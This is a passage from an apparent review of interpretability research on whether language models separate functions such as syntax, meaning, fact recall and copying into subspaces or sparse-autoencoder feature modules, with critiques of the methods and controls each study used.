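Ablating only units would have suggested that the tanh networks had no separable functions. The matrices that Armstrong and colleagues call flat for school subjects could hide the same kind of separation. But transformer feed-forward layers use activation functions that resemble softplus much more than tanh, and in the softplus networks the units already showed most of the separation.

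### Syntax and meaning in small language models

For language models, Saha and colleagues trained the map on 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Training pulled paraphrases together in the meaning block and sentences with the same structure together in the syntax block, while pushing other sentences apart.

They tested the blocks on 627 new sentences by retrieval, which means finding the sentences whose vectors are closest to a given one. If the syntax block finds a structural match with frequency $r_{\text{syntax}}$ and the meaning block finds one with frequency $r_{\text{meaning}}$, the syntax score is

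$$\frac{r_{\text{syntax}} - r_{\text{meaning}}}{r_{\text{syntax}}} .$$

A score of 0 means both blocks do equally well, and 1 means only the syntax block ever succeeds. The meaning score swaps the blocks' roles and uses paraphrases. The table gives the syntax score first, then the meaning score, both counting only the closest sentence.

| Map | Pythia, 160 million parameters | Pythia, 410 million | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion |
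|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.66 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the middle column to GPT-2 XL, but the appendix lists those scores under the 410-million-parameter Pythia and gives GPT-2 XL separate scores. In all three models, separation is strong for subspaces but weak or absent for single units.

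This is not yet evidence of causal separability. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation, but in language models they measured only retrieval. They did not test whether removing the syntax block causes grammatical mistakes while leaving the model's understanding of the text intact, and they name such behavioral tests as a next step. Retrieval, like a probe, shows what information a vector contains, but not whether the model uses it. In the motion and color networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal well, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

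The syntax block may also respond to shared words rather than syntax. Each vector is an average over all the tokens in a sentence, which blurs word order but preserves information about which words occur. The paper's printed examples of sentences with the same structure all contain "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues found that such sentences rarely have the same token at the same position, but shared words at different positions would still make their averages similar.

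The weak scores for permutations are also hard to interpret, because the units, like those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, are coordinates of a layer's output vector (here the next-to-last layer) rather than feed-forward neurons. No activation function acts on these coordinates one at a time, so there is less reason to expect a model's functions to align with them. The comparison shows that subspaces separate syntax and meaning better than these coordinates do, but it doesn't test how well feed-forward neurons would separate them.

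### Whether the map creates the separation

A sufficiently flexible map might produce two neat blocks from any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm tracks the order in which the two names occur. They trained a map, replaced one part of the mapped vector with its value from another sentence, and counted how often the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With a complex nonlinear map, the success rate was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the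 task. Orthogonal maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions, as Saha and colleagues do, therefore rules out the worst case, in which the map succeeds perfectly on a model that cannot do the task.

Linear maps can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that intervening on a subspace can change a model's answer through a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), two inputs differ only in the first coordinate of a vector, by 1, and later layers read only the second coordinate. Copying the whole vector from one input to the other does not change the output. But copying only the part along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) moves both coordinates by 0.5, so the output changes by 0.5. Someone who saw only the second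 result would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the information the model uses.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions in six models with up to a billion parameters, using a standard method that makes the swapped-in answer as likely as possible. At 16,489 of 18,221 locations, copying the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole vector. Just before the output, the learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole vector, depending on the model. When they instead trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, the typical result was within 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective rather than the network.

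Saha and colleagues train their recurrent-network maps for a different goal, which is that each block contain enough information for its task. However, they also saved versions of the map during training and kept the one with the largest selective drops in accuracy on a quick ablation test. That choice favors large ablation effects, so their results need controls. They ran several:

- **Random maps.** In the motion and color networks, maps with the same amounts of stretching but random orientations had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps.
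- **Shuffled targets.** Maps trained after shuffling the correct answers had an average index of 0.010.
- **Overlapping tasks.** For pairs of tasks that share computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best index was 0.05 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh.
- **Random labels for images.** In an image classifier, invertible maps separated an image's content from its artistic style, but not when the labels were random.

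These controls make it unlikely that the maps created the double dissociations in the recurrent networks. For the language results, however, Saha and colleagues report neither a random-label control nor an untrained model. An untrained transformer would be especially informative because its averaged vectors would still vary with the words in a sentence. If a map could separate "syntax" from "meaning" in those vectors, we could infer little from the high scores about what the trained models had learned.

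### Modules built from sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look beyond single neurons. They find a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of China. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) groups features that activate together, much as MoEfication groups neurons.

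They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and existing autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, such as one asking for the capital of China, they took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighboring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then treated each connected set of the remaining features as a possible module. Usually, only two or three sets per prompt had much effect on the answer when ablated.

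The tasks combined a concept with a relation: ten countries with their capital, currency and language; eleven English words with their translations into three languages; and eight verbs with five changes, such as to the past tense. Deng and colleagues zeroed the module for the concept or relation in the prompt and amplified a different one. For example, when they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model answered "English" to a question about China's main language. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the new modules.

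| Modules replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In questions about country facts, either the concept or the relation can change while the other stays the same, so the two are largely separable. A larger, 9-billion-parameter version of the model gave similar results. Groups of features also worked better than single features. Using only the most influential feature from each module lowered the three success rates for country facts to 83%, 83% and 75%.

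The ablations were selective for two of the three tasks. Removing country modules left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs, and removing translation modules left it at 100% on both other tasks. Removing verb modules lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation, so those modules contained features that the model also needs for other tasks.

Deng and colleagues chose the modules partly by hand, using the effects of ablation, and set the amplification strength to whatever gave the highest success rate, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic. Their way of linking features also favors modules tied to a single token. "China" occurs once in the prompt, and any two features that are active only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1. A concept module may therefore be little more than the features that respond to the concept's name. Replacing it would then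 resemble editing the question, which separates the inputs to a computation but not necessarily the computations themselves. Most concept modules begin in the first layer, which fits this reading, while relation modules for countries and translation lie mostly in the later layers.

### The cost of modules that exist only in subspaces

If a function has its own neurons, engineers can make the model smaller or faster by deleting those neurons, or by skipping them when the function is not needed. If the function instead occupies a subspace, they can stop a feed-forward layer from writing along a direction $d$ of length 1 by replacing every write vector $c_i$ with $c_i - (d \cdot c_i)\,d$. This changes almost every neuron a little but removes none, so the layer is no smaller and needs as much computation as before. Subspaces also make it harder to study one function at a time, because each subspace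 involves a weighted combination of many neurons that serve other functions as well.

A second drawback is that the search usually has to begin with named functions. Saha and colleagues needed sentence pairs that differed in syntax or meaning before they could train a map, and everything else the model does went into the third block. A function that nobody thought to test would stay in that block. Clustering neurons by co-activation, as Yu and colleagues did, does not require naming functions first.

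Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, show that naming the functions first is not always necessary. They assume that a subspace holds something like a variable, such as the identity of the previous word, with one value at a time. Vectors with the same value then lie close together within that subspace, while a subspace that mixes two variables spreads them out. The method learns a rotation that minimizes each vector's distance to its nearest neighbor within every subspace, and it merges subspaces that still share a lot of information.

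In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information at a time, swapped each block in turn, and measured how concentrated the effect was. A score of 0 means all blocks matter equally, and a score near 1 means a single block accounts for nearly all of the effect. The learned blocks averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for blocks of unrotated coordinates and 0.56 for blocks built from sparse-autoencoder features. They report the settings that did best on these same tests, which favors their method. In one layer, different blocks held the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic.

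They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it with prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Asked which prize Planck won, the model repeated the prompt's claim about 60% of the time. Replacing the name throughout the prompt with an invented one disrupts the model's use of stored knowledge. When they swapped in a single block of 256 numbers, out of 1,536, from such a prompt, the model repeated the false claim every time. Swapping in the same block from a prompt that disrupted only copying did not change how often the model answered from stored knowledge. A different block, of 64 numbers, affected copying but not stored knowledge. This is close to a double dissociation between recalling a fact and copying one. The method found both blocks without labels, but Huang and Hahn had to design prompts for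 each function to learn which block served it.
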